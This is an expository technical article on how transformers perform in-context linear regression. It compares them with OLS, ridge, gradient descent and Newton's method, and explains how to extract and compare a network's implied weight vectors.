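# Recovering implied weights from a transformer's in-context predictions

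## In-context linear regression and its standard solutions

Implied weights are the coefficients of the linear function that best reproduces a neural network's predictions while the examples in its prompt stay fixed. The network itself outputs only one number per input, not the coefficients. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues introduced implied weights in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022) to identify the procedure a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, uses to solve a regression problem from examples.

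In-context learning is the ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt while the network's parameters stay unchanged. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate it with translation. A prompt pairs *maison* with *house* and *chat* with *cat*, then ends on *chien*, and the language model continues with *dog*. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, mention a model that writes a new file for a software repository in the style of the files already in its prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, contrasts pretraining, which changes the parameters over many tasks, with in-context learning, which changes only the intermediate values the network computes as it processes the prompt.

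With language it is hard to say what the ideal inference from a handful of examples would be. Linear regression avoids the difficulty. A hidden vector w of d numbers, the weights, turns each input x into a label y = w·x, sometimes with noise added. The prompt holds n labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), which together form the context, and then an unlabelled input, the query, for which the network predicts a value. Statisticians have known good answers to this problem for a long time, so researchers can compare the network with each of them. ("Weights" here means the d coefficients of the linear rule. The network's own adjustable numbers, often millions of them, are its parameters.)

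### The network and its training

A transformer represents each item in a sequence, called a token, as a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step first combines information across positions. For each position, it scores how well the other positions' vectors match that position's own, turns the scores into proportions, and adds up the vectors' contents in those proportions. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector, so information from earlier layers persists. The vectors inside the stack are called activations, or hidden states. In the models discussed here, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, and a final linear map, the readout, converts the last vector at a position into a prediction.

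Garg and colleagues trained such a network only on regression problems. For each training sequence, they drew a weight vector w from the standard Gaussian distribution N(0, I) in 20 dimensions, drew inputs from the same distribution, and computed the labels without noise. They interleaved inputs and labels as x₁, w·x₁, x₂, w·x₂, and so on. Each label is a single number, so they padded it with zeros to the length of an input, and a learned linear layer mapped both into the network's 256-dimensional internal space. The network had 12 layers, 8 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) per layer, and 9.5 million parameters.

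At each input xᵢ, the network predicts the label that follows, and the training loss is the squared error of these predictions, averaged over all positions. A full-length sequence of 41 pairs therefore contains 41 regression problems, with contexts of 0 to 40 examples. Training ran for 500,000 steps, each on 64 new sequences, and took about 7 hours on a single graphics card. To speed up training, Garg and colleagues began with inputs that had only five non-zero coordinates and sequences of 11 pairs, then added one coordinate and two pairs every 2,000 steps. Much of the later work follows this procedure. Akyürek and colleagues followed its training guidelines, and Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, used the same dimension, context length and learning rate.

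The trained network predicts well for weight vectors that were not used in training. Its error, scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Recall of training tasks cannot explain this, because Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best-fitting of the 32 million weight vectors used in training would leave an error of about 0.2. The parameters must therefore encode some way of computing the answer from the context.

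### The reference estimators

The n inputs form the rows of a matrix X, and their labels form a vector y. Two summaries of the context recur below. The d×d moment matrix S = XᵀX describes how the input coordinates vary together, and the vector Xᵀy describes how they vary with the labels. A context with a single example, the input (3, 4) with label 10, is small enough to work through by hand.

**Ordinary least squares (OLS)** picks the weights that minimise the squared error on the context, ‖y − Xw‖². With at least d examples in general position there is one minimiser:

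ŵ = S⁻¹Xᵀy

With fewer examples than dimensions, S has no inverse, and infinitely many weight vectors fit the context perfectly. In the small example, these are all the w with 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 10. OLS then takes the solution with the smallest norm, which here is (1.2, 1.6). In the formula, the pseudo-inverse S⁺ replaces S⁻¹; it inverts S along the directions in which the inputs vary and gives zero along the rest. When the labels have no noise, the result is the projection of the true w onto the subspace that the context's inputs span. Garg and colleagues use this solution as the ideal answer for short contexts. Even so, 10 examples in 20 dimensions leave w undetermined along half of the dimensions, and the best achievable error on their scale is 0.5.

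**Ridge regression** adds a penalty on large weights and minimises ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖², which gives

ŵ = (S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

The inverse exists for any positive λ, however short the context. The penalty shrinks the estimate towards zero, most strongly along directions in which the inputs vary little. Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue s, the component of the estimate is s/(s + λ) times its least-squares value. In the small example the only non-zero eigenvalue is 3² + 4² = 25, so λ = 25 halves the estimate to (0.6, 0.8). As λ goes to zero, the ridge estimate approaches the minimum-norm OLS estimate.

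**Gradient descent** starts from w₀ = 0 and repeatedly moves the weights a little way downhill on the squared error:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − (η/n)(Swₖ − Xᵀy)

With step size η, the first step of gradient descent gives w₁ = (η/n)Σyᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a query is therefore a sum of the context's labels, each weighted in proportion to the inner product of its input with the query. Attention computes a similar sum, which led researchers to construct transformers that run gradient descent. Further steps bring the weights closer to the least-squares solution. In the small example with η = 0.01, each step closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so the weights reach (0.3, 0.4) after one step and then approach (1.2, 1.6).

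Gradient descent slows down when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The largest eigenvalue of S limits how big η can be before the iteration diverges, and a step size small enough to prevent this makes slow progress in the direction with the smallest eigenvalue. Fu and colleagues give the standard result that coming within ε of the solution takes on the order of κ·log(1/ε) steps, where the condition number κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of S to the smallest.

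**Newton's iteration** works on the inverse of S instead of on the weights. It keeps a matrix M, its current guess at the inverse, and improves it by

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ, starting from M₀ = αS

The weights after k rounds are wₖ = MₖXᵀy. The error of the guess is I − MₖS, and substituting the update gives I − Mₖ₊₁S = (I − MₖS)², so each round squares the error. In the small example, three quarters of the gap remains after one step of gradient descent, and suppose Newton starts with the same gap before its first round. Reducing the gap to one part in ten thousand then takes 31 more steps of gradient descent or five rounds of Newton. In general the number of rounds grows as log κ + log log(1/ε), although each round multiplies whole matrices and so takes more computation than a gradient step. The constant α must be positive and strictly below 2/‖SSᵀ‖, where ‖SSᵀ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of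 SSᵀ. Fu and colleagues give the limit itself as the starting value, but with that choice the guess along the leading direction drops to zero after one round and stays there.

**The posterior mean** comes from probability instead of optimisation. If the weight vectors come from a known distribution, the prior, Bayes' rule turns a context into a distribution over the weight vectors that could have produced it. The posterior mean is the average of that distribution. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the label's average given the context and query, which for a linear task is the query times the posterior mean. A network that perfectly minimised its training loss, the expected squared error, would therefore predict with the posterior mean, regardless of how it computed the prediction.

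For Gaussian weights the posterior mean is a ridge estimate. Let each weight have prior variance τ² and let the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance σ². The log of the posterior density is then, up to a constant,

−‖y − Xw‖²/(2σ²) − ‖w‖²/(2τ²)

Multiplying the log posterior by −2σ² gives the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². The posterior is Gaussian, so its mean is also its mode, which is the ridge solution. Shrinkage increases with label noise and decreases as the prior widens. As the noise goes to zero, the estimate tends to minimum-norm OLS, which is therefore optimal in the noiseless setup of Garg and colleagues.

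A different prior gives a different posterior mean. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for training on a finite list of equally likely tasks t₁, …, t_M. The posterior mean is then an average of the listed tasks, weighted in proportion to exp(−‖y − Xtₘ‖²/(2σ²)), so tasks that fit the context badly get little weight. Suppose the list holds only (2, 1) and (0, 2), with σ² = 1. The first task fits the small example exactly, the second misses by 2, and the estimate is about (1.76, 1.12). Ridge could never return that vector from this context, because with one example it always returns a multiple of the input (3, 4). The two estimates converge as the list grows. Turnbull and Simon call the finite-list estimate the memorising solution and ridge the generalising one. With a finite list, the memorising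 solution minimises the training loss, even though it does badly on tasks outside the list.

### Estimators and algorithms

An estimator is a function from a context to a weight vector, and an algorithm is a sequence of steps that computes an estimator. Of the methods named in the previous section, OLS, ridge and the posterior mean are estimators, because they are defined by the weights they return, while gradient descent and Newton's iteration are algorithms.

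Suppose two programs fit a linear regression to 40 examples in 20 dimensions. One forms S, inverts it by elimination and multiplies the inverse by Xᵀy. The other starts at zero and takes thousands of small gradient steps. Both return the OLS weights, the second to any desired precision given enough steps. The two methods still agree when examples are scarce. Every gradient is a combination of the context's inputs, so the weights stay in the subspace those inputs span, and *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) identifies the minimum-norm solution as the point to which gradient descent converges. The outputs alone are therefore not enough to tell which program produced them.

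Stopping gradient descent early changes the estimator, so four steps and five steps define different functions of the context. Both shrink the weights much as ridge does. Hastie and colleagues point to earlier work that proves a tight link between early stopping and ridge, but the two are not identical. On the small example, four steps with η = 0.01 recover 68 per cent of the least-squares weights, as does ridge with λ of about 11.6. When the input is doubled to (6, 8), the same four steps recover all of them, while the same ridge penalty recovers 90 per cent. A match on one context can therefore be a coincidence, since two estimators are equal only if they agree on every context.

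The distinction is relevant to what a trained transformer might have learned. *From Approximation to Emergence* says that a model "may learn an optimizer, not only an estimator". Earlier work had established what kinds of function the network could learn, and Akyürek and colleagues set out to learn how it arrives at its predictions. An error of 0.0006 does not show whether the model learned an optimizer or how it arrives at its predictions, because OLS, ridge with a light penalty, and Newton's iteration run for enough rounds would all produce a small error.

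A regression program can print its weight vector, but Fu and colleagues note that the transformer does not explicitly learn one. Whatever plays that role may be spread over many activations. A researcher can still hold the context fixed, change the query and record the prediction, as often as needed. The problem is to infer from these predictions alone what the network has learned from the context.

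## Why a weight vector was expected inside the network

Researchers expected weights because several groups had found close parallels between transformer layers and steps of gradient descent. Their evidence is strongest for the claim that a transformer can represent gradient descent, weaker for the claim that training produces it in a simplified network, and weakest for the claim that full transformers use it. A network can also predict labels without computing weights, for example by answering each query with the average label of the nearest inputs in the context.

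### One attention layer as one gradient step

The parallel is easiest to see in linear self-attention, which is attention without softmax, the function that turns scores into proportions. Each context token holds an input together with its label, eᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ). The query token is e_q = (x_q, 0), with a zero in place of the unknown label. Two matrices, W_K and W_Q, determine the scores, and a third, W_V, determines what each token contributes. The output at the query's position is a sum over the context tokens:

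Σ (W_V eᵢ)(W_K eᵢ · W_Q e_q)

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, give a simple choice of matrices. W_K and W_Q keep the input part of a token and delete the label, so the score is xᵢ·x_q. W_V deletes the input and multiplies the label by a constant η, so the contribution is (0, ηyᵢ). The last coordinate of the output is then

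ŷ = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q)

One step of gradient descent from zero gives the same prediction, because its weights are w₁ = ηΣyᵢxᵢ. (Here η absorbs the factor 1/n in the earlier formula.)

The two calculations differ in their order. Suppose the context holds (3, 4) with label 10 and (2, −1) with label 3, the query is (1, 1), and η = 0.01. Gradient descent adds 10·(3, 4) and 3·(2, −1), scales the result to get the weights (0.36, 0.37), and multiplies these by the query to get 0.73. Attention first takes the inner products of the query with the two inputs, 7 and 1, then multiplies them by the labels to get 70 and 3, and scales the total to get 0.73. The vector (0.36, 0.37) never appears in any activation. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) describes earlier models as predicting the label without predicting the weights, and makes outputting a weight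 vector a separate task.

More layers can carry out more steps, still without storing weights. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that the network can record its progress in the labels. If a step changes the weights by Δw, the error on an example becomes

(w + Δw)·xᵢ − yᵢ = w·xᵢ − (yᵢ − Δw·xᵢ)

Changing the weights by Δw has the same effect as subtracting Δw·xᵢ from each label. An attention layer can make this subtraction at every position, and the next layer works on the updated labels. The query's label entry starts at zero and is updated the same way, so it ends as the negative of the prediction, and the readout reverses the sign.

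When the only example is (3, 4) with label 10, the first layer lowers the label to 7.5 and the entry for the query (1, 1) to −0.7. The second layer lowers them to 5.625 and −1.225. Two steps of gradient descent give the weights (0.525, 0.7), which predict 1.225 for the query, the same as the final entry with its sign flipped.

Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that a stack of linear attention layers that attend only to the context tokens has an implied weight vector whatever its parameters are. After each layer, the query's label entry is −w·x_q, where w can depend non-linearly on the context but does not depend on the query. A linear transformer therefore has exact implied weights even before training, so finding them is not evidence that it runs gradient descent.

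### Constructions for the standard transformer

Akyürek and colleagues showed that a single layer of a standard transformer, including softmax and the feed-forward network, can perform each of four basic operations: copying numbers between positions, multiplying matrices, dividing, and applying a linear map plus a constant. Position information directs attention to the token that holds the required numbers. The feed-forward network multiplies using its non-linear function, GeLU, because GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b) is nearly proportional to ab for small a and b.

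They assembled two regression algorithms from these operations. Their first theorem is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a hidden size of order d can take one gradient step on the ridge objective for a single example. The construction computes the error w·x − y, multiplies it by x, adds the penalty term, and writes the updated weights into the hidden state. It then copies the weights to the position of the next input and multiplies them by that input. Unlike the linear attention layer, this network holds the weight vector as d separate numbers.

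The second theorem concerns the exact ridge solution, which requires the inverse of S + λI. That matrix is λI plus one term xᵢxᵢᵀ for each example, and the Sherman–Morrison formula updates an inverse when one such term arrives:

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹xxᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x)

For the single example (3, 4) with label 10 and λ = 25, one update from A⁻¹ = I/25 gives the ridge weights (0.6, 0.8) found earlier. The transformer again needs a fixed number of layers per update, but its hidden size is of order d² because it has to store a d×d matrix.

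Both theorems show what a transformer can represent, but neither implies that training finds it. Each covers one update, so a pass over n examples takes a number of layers proportional to n. The main network that Akyürek and colleagues trained had 16 layers for contexts of up to 40 examples, which is too few layers to run either construction one example at a time.

### What training finds in linear networks

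Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training leads to the simpler construction. They trained one linear attention layer on contexts of 10 examples in 10 dimensions, with inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, Gaussian weights and no noise. The loss included only the error on the query prediction. They compared the trained layer with the same layer using the constructed matrices, with the step size η tuned on 10,000 tasks.

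On 10,000 validation tasks, the two layers made almost identical predictions. Their input gradients also agreed almost perfectly. These gradients are the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the query, and for a linear map they equal the weights.

Different algorithms can produce the same outputs, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the parameters. After a simple rescaling, the trained matrices matched the constructed ones, and a layer built from the average of the two sets had the same loss. The losses of the trained and constructed layers rose together when the inputs or weights were larger than in training. Both layers diverged when applied repeatedly, but when each update was scaled by 0.75, their losses fell together over 50 repetitions.

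Mahankali and colleagues proved why this happens for standard Gaussian inputs and weights and noisy labels, where the best possible predictor is ridge regression. They showed that the training loss equals a constant plus the expected squared distance between the ridge weights and the layer's implied weights, which they call its effective linear predictor. One linear layer cannot produce the ridge weights, because its output is at most a quadratic function of the examples and ridge needs a matrix inverse. The closest it can come on average is ηXᵀy, which is one gradient step. The proof shows that replacing the ridge weights with ηXᵀy in the loss leaves the gradient of the loss unchanged. It uses the symmetry of the distribution of contexts, which stays the same when all the inputs are rotated or the signs of all the labels are flipped.

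Training must still reach this optimum, and the loss is not convex. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that it does under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They assumed a special starting point, in which only the entry that reads labels and the block that compares inputs are non-zero, and these are small and balanced in size. For inputs with covariance Λ and training contexts of N examples, the trained layer's prediction from M examples is

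ŷ = x_qᵀ Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ, where Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ/N) I

Everything after x_qᵀ is the implied weight vector. For standard Gaussian inputs, Γ⁻¹ scales the sum by 1/(1 + (d + 1)/N), or about 0.66 with 20 dimensions and 40 examples. This shrinkage is useful when the context is short and the sum is a noisy estimate of w. But it is fixed after training, so even with unlimited examples at test time, the implied weights would approach 0.66w instead of w. Γ also depends on the training inputs, so the layer can predict poorly when the input distribution changes.

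When the inputs vary unevenly, one plain gradient step estimates w poorly, because with many examples it approaches a multiple of Λw. Preconditioned gradient descent largely corrects this by multiplying the gradient by Γ⁻¹, which lengthens the step in directions where the inputs vary little. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) independently derived the same optimum in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*.

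Deeper linear networks do better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network that applies the same parameters twice and a five-layer network with separate parameters in each layer. Both had lower losses than the same number of tuned gradient steps. A variant that they named GD++ described them much better. Besides taking a gradient step, each of its layers changes the inputs:

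xⱼ ← (I − γS)xⱼ

This turns each eigenvalue s of S into s(1 − γs)². With γ = 0.1, eigenvalues of 5 and 1 become 1.25 and 0.81, so the condition number falls from 5 to about 1.5 and the next gradient step makes faster progress. Von Oswald and colleagues found a similar value, γ = 0.099, in two-layer networks trained on 25 examples.

GD++ can converge faster than ordinary gradient descent. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that, with suitable settings, it comes within ε of the least-squares prediction in O(log κ + log log(1/ε)) layers, the rate given earlier for Newton's iteration. The results on deep linear networks are therefore compatible with the rival account of Fu and colleagues, who compare trained transformers with Newton's method.

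Ahn and colleagues connected GD++ to the training loss of linear transformers of any depth, with some blocks of the parameters fixed at zero. They proved that the gradient of the loss comes arbitrarily close to zero among parameter settings that combine preconditioned gradient steps with the input change of GD++. For standard Gaussian inputs, the algorithm at these near-zero-gradient points is exactly GD++.

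Such a point need not be a minimum, so Ahn and colleagues also trained three-layer networks on five-dimensional problems, repeating each experiment five times. The input covariance Σ had eigenvalues between 0.0625 and 1 and random eigenvectors. In one experiment, with 20 examples per context, the layers could not change the inputs. The learned preconditioners approached multiples of Σ⁻¹ and stayed far from multiples of the identity, which rules out plain gradient descent. In another, with 10 examples, the layers could also change the inputs, and the learned matrices again had the predicted form. The loss came close to zero in both experiments. But because the zero blocks were fixed in advance, training could only produce algorithms of this general type.

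### From linear attention to full transformers

The match with gradient descent is worse when attention uses softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a layer with one softmax head could not reach the loss of a single gradient step, while two heads came much closer. Their explanation is that the exponential in softmax is roughly 1 + z for small scores z, so each head adds an unwanted constant to the scores, and subtracting one head from another removes it. The trained parameters showed this cancellation, but the loss remained above that of gradient descent and the input gradients did not fully agree. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the activations, also worsened the match.

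Other parts of the standard design interfered less. A 12-layer transformer with feed-forward networks and four linear attention heads per layer still behaved much like GD++. Von Oswald and colleagues also placed inputs and labels in separate tokens, as Garg and colleagues had done. A two-layer network then matched one gradient step, apparently because its first layer copied each label into the token of its input. This worked only with softmax in the first layer.

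There is good reason to doubt that these results extend to full transformers, because they depend more on the architecture than on the task. A linear attention layer can compute only a narrow class of functions, which includes one gradient step, so some resemblance is to be expected. Mahankali and colleagues also proved that even when the labels come from random non-linear functions, such as neural networks with random parameters, the best linear attention layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression problem.

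GD++ is also suspect because von Oswald and colleagues introduced it after plain gradient descent had failed to fit the deeper networks. For five layers, they tuned a step size and a γ for every layer, and that many adjustable numbers make a close fit easier to get.

When a prompt pairs French words with English ones, a language model has probably already learned the translation of the next word, and the examples mainly indicate which task to perform. The regression networks, by contrast, have to infer the task's weights from the prompt, and they were trained only to do this.

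The suspicion that GD++ is just a curve fitted after the fact has the best answer, because Ahn and colleagues derived its form from the training loss. Their analysis also explains why one-layer networks show only plain gradient descent. A change to the inputs can affect the prediction only through a later layer, and a one-layer network has none.

The reply is weaker for softmax attention. The cancellation between heads suggests that training pushes the network towards a gradient step despite the softmax. Akyürek and colleagues compared standard transformers with several methods. One gradient step was the closest match to a one-layer network, but the fit was poor. Deeper networks came closer to ridge regression and then to OLS. This supports the view that full transformers solve the regression problem, but does not show that they do so by gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues expected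 their findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process" in language models.

The guarantee of exact implied weights also requires linear attention. Ahn and colleagues studied one layer in which the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, replaces softmax. The best matrices have the same form as in the linear case when the inputs are standard Gaussian and one row of the parameters is fixed at zero, but the prediction uses only the examples whose inner product with the query has one particular sign. Which examples are used therefore depends on the query, so no single weight vector reproduces the predictions for every query. In a full transformer, an implied weight vector is thus a hypothesis, to be tested by fitting one to the network's predictions.

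## How implied weights are extracted

Once the context is fixed, the network's prediction depends only on the query. Garg and colleagues studied this function of the query directly, and Akyürek and colleagues fitted a linear map to it by least squares. The fit uses the network's own predictions as labels. The true weights play no part, so the result describes the network even where the network is wrong. The procedure has five steps:

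1. Draw a task and a context D of n labelled examples.
2. Draw T test inputs and stack them as the rows of a matrix X′.
3. For each test input, run the network on D followed by that input, and record the prediction. The T predictions form the vector ŷ.
4. Solve ŵ = (X′ᵀX′)⁻¹X′ᵀŷ.
5. Repeat with other contexts and other context lengths.

Step 4 applies the OLS formula again, this time to the test inputs. It gives the w that minimises Σ(ŷⱼ − w·x′ⱼ)², which is how Akyürek and colleagues define implied weights. The researcher's regression on T predictions is separate from the one the network solves using the n examples in its context. With three examples in 20 dimensions, the network's problem is badly underdetermined, but the researcher can still collect 200 predictions and find ŵ precisely.

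Later versions differ mainly in the number of test inputs. *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) uses 2d test inputs, which is 40 for most of its linear tasks, and describes step 4 as solving a system of equations. A system of 2d equations in d unknowns has an exact solution only if the predictions are linear, so the paper presumably uses least squares in practice. Fu and colleagues set T much larger than d and use the formula above.

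With a single input coordinate, a plot can replace the calculation. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) fixes 50 examples and plots the network's predictions at 100 points as a curve, which lies close to the least-squares line. A second plot shows the predictions with all but one of the network's output weights set to zero. The curve is still near the line, so most of the prediction passes through that one weight.

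A network that outputs its weight vector directly needs no extraction. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* trains a network to do this, and *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) extends the task to classification with labels of +1 and −1. But these networks are trained on a different target, so their weight vectors are not evidence about networks trained only to predict labels.

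### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the context holds the input (1, 0) with label 2 and the input (1, 1) with label 3. OLS fits both examples exactly with the weights (2, 1). Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives (1.4, 0.8). Starting from zero weights, one gradient step on half the summed squared error with step size 0.3 gives 0.3·Xᵀy = 0.3·(5, 3) = (1.5, 0.9). The table lists each method's predictions for four test inputs and how its weights compare with the ridge weights.

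| Method | Weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | Cosine with ridge | Squared distance from ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.40 |
| Ridge | (1.4, 0.8) | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient step | (1.5, 0.9) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.9998 | 0.02 |

Suppose a network returns 1.4, 0.8, 2.2 and 0.6. For these test inputs, X′ᵀX′ is three times the identity matrix, and X′ᵀŷ is (4.2, 2.4). Dividing by three gives (1.4, 0.8), which are the ridge weights. These weights reproduce all four predictions. The query (1, −1) alone would not distinguish ridge from the gradient step, because both predict 0.6 there.

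Suppose instead that the network returns 2.0 for (1, 1). No linear map can produce these predictions, because (1, 1) is the sum of the first two inputs and a linear map would have to return 1.4 + 0.8 = 2.2. The fit now gives weights of (1.333, 0.733) and residuals of 0.067, 0.067, −0.067 and 0, so the deviation at one input has changed the weights and spread over three of the predictions. These residuals are the non-linear remainder at the test inputs. If the researcher had used only the first two inputs, the fit would have returned (1.4, 0.8) with no residuals, and the researcher would have missed the deviation.

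### Choosing the test inputs

The same problem arises in any dimension. With exactly d test inputs in general position, a linear map can match any set of predictions, so the residuals are zero whatever function the network computes. Testing whether the predictions are linear therefore requires more than d inputs.

More inputs also make the estimate more stable. As a rough model, treat the network's deviations from linearity as independent random errors with variance δ². For standard Gaussian test inputs and T > d + 1, the expected squared error of ŵ is then

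dδ²/(T − d − 1)

In 20 dimensions this is 20δ² for 22 test inputs, 1.05δ² for the 40 that Panwar and colleagues use, and 0.11δ² for 200. Forty is enough if the deviations are small, but the larger T that Fu and colleagues use is safer. Repeating a query does not help, because the network returns the same prediction each time.

The estimate is least reliable along directions in which the test inputs vary little. The condition number of X′ᵀX′ measures how unevenly the inputs vary across directions. It is 1 in the two-dimensional example. For standard Gaussian inputs in many dimensions, it is about 34 when T = 2d and 3.7 when T = 10d.

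Fu and colleagues draw test inputs from the same distribution as the context inputs. In some of their experiments, half the eigenvalues of the input covariance are 100 and half are 1. Test inputs then vary ten times as much in some directions as in others, and a deviation of a given size shifts the implied weights ten times as far along the directions with less variation. Standard Gaussian test inputs would remove this imbalance but would differ from the context inputs.

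There is good reason to use inputs like those seen in training, because training did not reward accuracy on others. Garg and colleagues fixed a context and moved the query away from the origin in a random direction. With 20 or 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the predictions followed the true linear function as long as the query was not much longer than a typical input. With 10 examples, they followed the projection of the true function onto the span of the context. Doubling the query's length, or shrinking it by a factor of up to 16, raised the error only slightly.

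Querying the network with unit vectors would give the weights directly if the network were linear, because a linear map's prediction for (1, 0, …, 0) is its first weight. One drawback is that unit vectors are unusually short, since a typical standard Gaussian input in 20 dimensions has length 4.5, but they are still within the range that Garg and colleagues found to be safe. The greater drawback is that d unit vectors provide only d test inputs, which leaves none to check whether the network deviates from a linear map.

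Test inputs must also extend beyond the span of the context. If the only example is (3, 4) with label 10, the weights (1.2, 1.6) and (2, 1) give the same prediction for every multiple of (3, 4), but for the query (4, −3) the first gives 0 and the second gives 5. Reusing the context's inputs as queries therefore wouldn't show how the network predicts in directions the context doesn't determine.

The standard formula has no intercept, so a constant that the network adds to every prediction can distort the fitted weights. In the two-dimensional example, adding 0.1 to all four ridge predictions changes the weights from (1.4, 0.8) to (1.5, 0.833), because the test inputs do not average to zero. Adding a column of ones to X′ lets the fit estimate the constant separately. Alternatively, including −x′ for every test input x′ makes the constant cancel out of X′ᵀŷ. The missing intercept matters less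 when there are many test inputs from a distribution centred on zero.

Extraction runs the network separately for each test input because it needs many equations about the same function. Garg and colleagues point out that one pass yields a prediction at every position in the prompt, but each of those predictions uses a different context, so the pass gives only one equation about each of many functions. Placing several test inputs one after another in the same prompt would not work either, because the later ones could attend to the earlier ones and would no longer share a context.

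Panwar and colleagues average their errors over 1,280 prompts. Extracting weights from that many prompts at 40 context lengths, with 40 test inputs each, takes about two million predictions. The researcher can compute the activations for each context once and reuse them for every query, because no position in these networks uses information from later ones.

### Comparing predictors

Akyürek and colleagues compare the network with textbook methods in two ways. Write A(D)(x′) for the prediction that a method A makes for the query x′ from the context D. The squared prediction difference (SPD) between two methods is

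SPD(A₁, A₂) = E[(A₁(D)(x′) − A₂(D)(x′))²]

averaged over contexts and queries. The implied-weight distance (ILWD) compares their weights:

ILWD(A₁, A₂) = E‖ŵ₁ − ŵ₂‖²

averaged over contexts and sets of test inputs. For ridge regression and other linear methods, Akyürek and colleagues use the actual weights. A non-linear method, such as averaging the labels of the three nearest inputs, needs a fit of its own, and ILWD then compares the closest linear maps.

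SPD takes much less computation to estimate than ILWD. One query per context is enough for SPD if there are many contexts, and a single pass gives a prediction for every context length. ILWD needs at least d predictions for each context at each length.

For linear methods, SPD and ILWD are closely related. If two methods' weights differ by Δ and the queries have mean zero and covariance Σ, the expected squared difference in predictions is ΔᵀΣΔ. With standard Gaussian queries, the main setting used by Akyürek and colleagues, this equals ‖Δ‖², so SPD and ILWD are identical. ILWD can then add information only if at least one method is non-linear. With the uneven covariance used by Fu and colleagues, a weight error along a strong direction adds 100 times as much to SPD as an equal error along a weak one, while ILWD counts both equally.

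Panwar and colleagues compare weight vectors by their mean squared error, which is the squared distance divided by d. They compare the implied weights with the true weights to measure accuracy, and with the weights of reference estimators to measure similarity. When the context is too short to determine the task, a network can match the best estimator and still be far from the true weights.

Fu and colleagues use cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their norms. They average it over context lengths from 1 to n and then over contexts. They prefer it to distance because the errors are usually small and the direction of the weights is meaningful, but report that distance leads to the same observations.

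In the two-dimensional example, however, cosine similarity misses most of the difference between the methods. All three weight vectors have a cosine above 0.998 with the ridge weights, yet the squared distance is 20 times as large for OLS as for the gradient step. Ridge and early-stopped gradient descent differ from OLS largely in how much they shrink the weights, and cosine similarity does not depend on length. With a single in-context example, OLS, ridge with any penalty, and gradient descent with a small step size all return positive multiples of that example's input, so every pair has a cosine of exactly 1.

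Distance has the opposite weakness, because two short vectors are always close together. The weights (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are at right angles, but their squared distance is 0.02, the same as that between ridge and the gradient step above. In tasks with sparse weights or weights of +1 and −1, Panwar and colleagues found that the implied weights were close to those of OLS when there were few examples. They conjecture that this was because both were near zero. It is therefore best to report both distance and cosine.

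### The input gradient

The input gradient is a quicker way to extract the weights, because for a linear predictor it equals the weights at every query. One forward and one backward pass through a transformer give all d components. Garg and colleagues computed the gradient for 1,280 random prompts and measured its cosine similarity with the true weights and with their projection onto the span of the context. The gradient aligned almost perfectly with the projection at every context length, and with the true weights once the context held at least 20 examples. Cosine similarity ignores length, so this result does not show whether the implied weights had the right length.

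Von Oswald and colleagues closed this gap by recording both the cosine similarity and the distance between gradients. They also trained networks on sine waves, where the prediction is a non-linear function of the query. They note that in this case the prediction and its gradient give only the first two terms of a Taylor approximation, the function's value and slope at one point.

The gradient can therefore disagree with a fit over many inputs. If a network predicts w·x + 0.01·sin(100x₁), where x₁ is the first coordinate of the query, its predictions are always within 0.01 of the linear map w·x, but the first component of its gradient ranges from w₁ − 1 to w₁ + 1. If a network instead averages the labels of the three nearest inputs, its prediction is constant until one of those neighbours changes. Its gradient is then zero almost everywhere, although a fit over many queries would pick up the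 overall trend.

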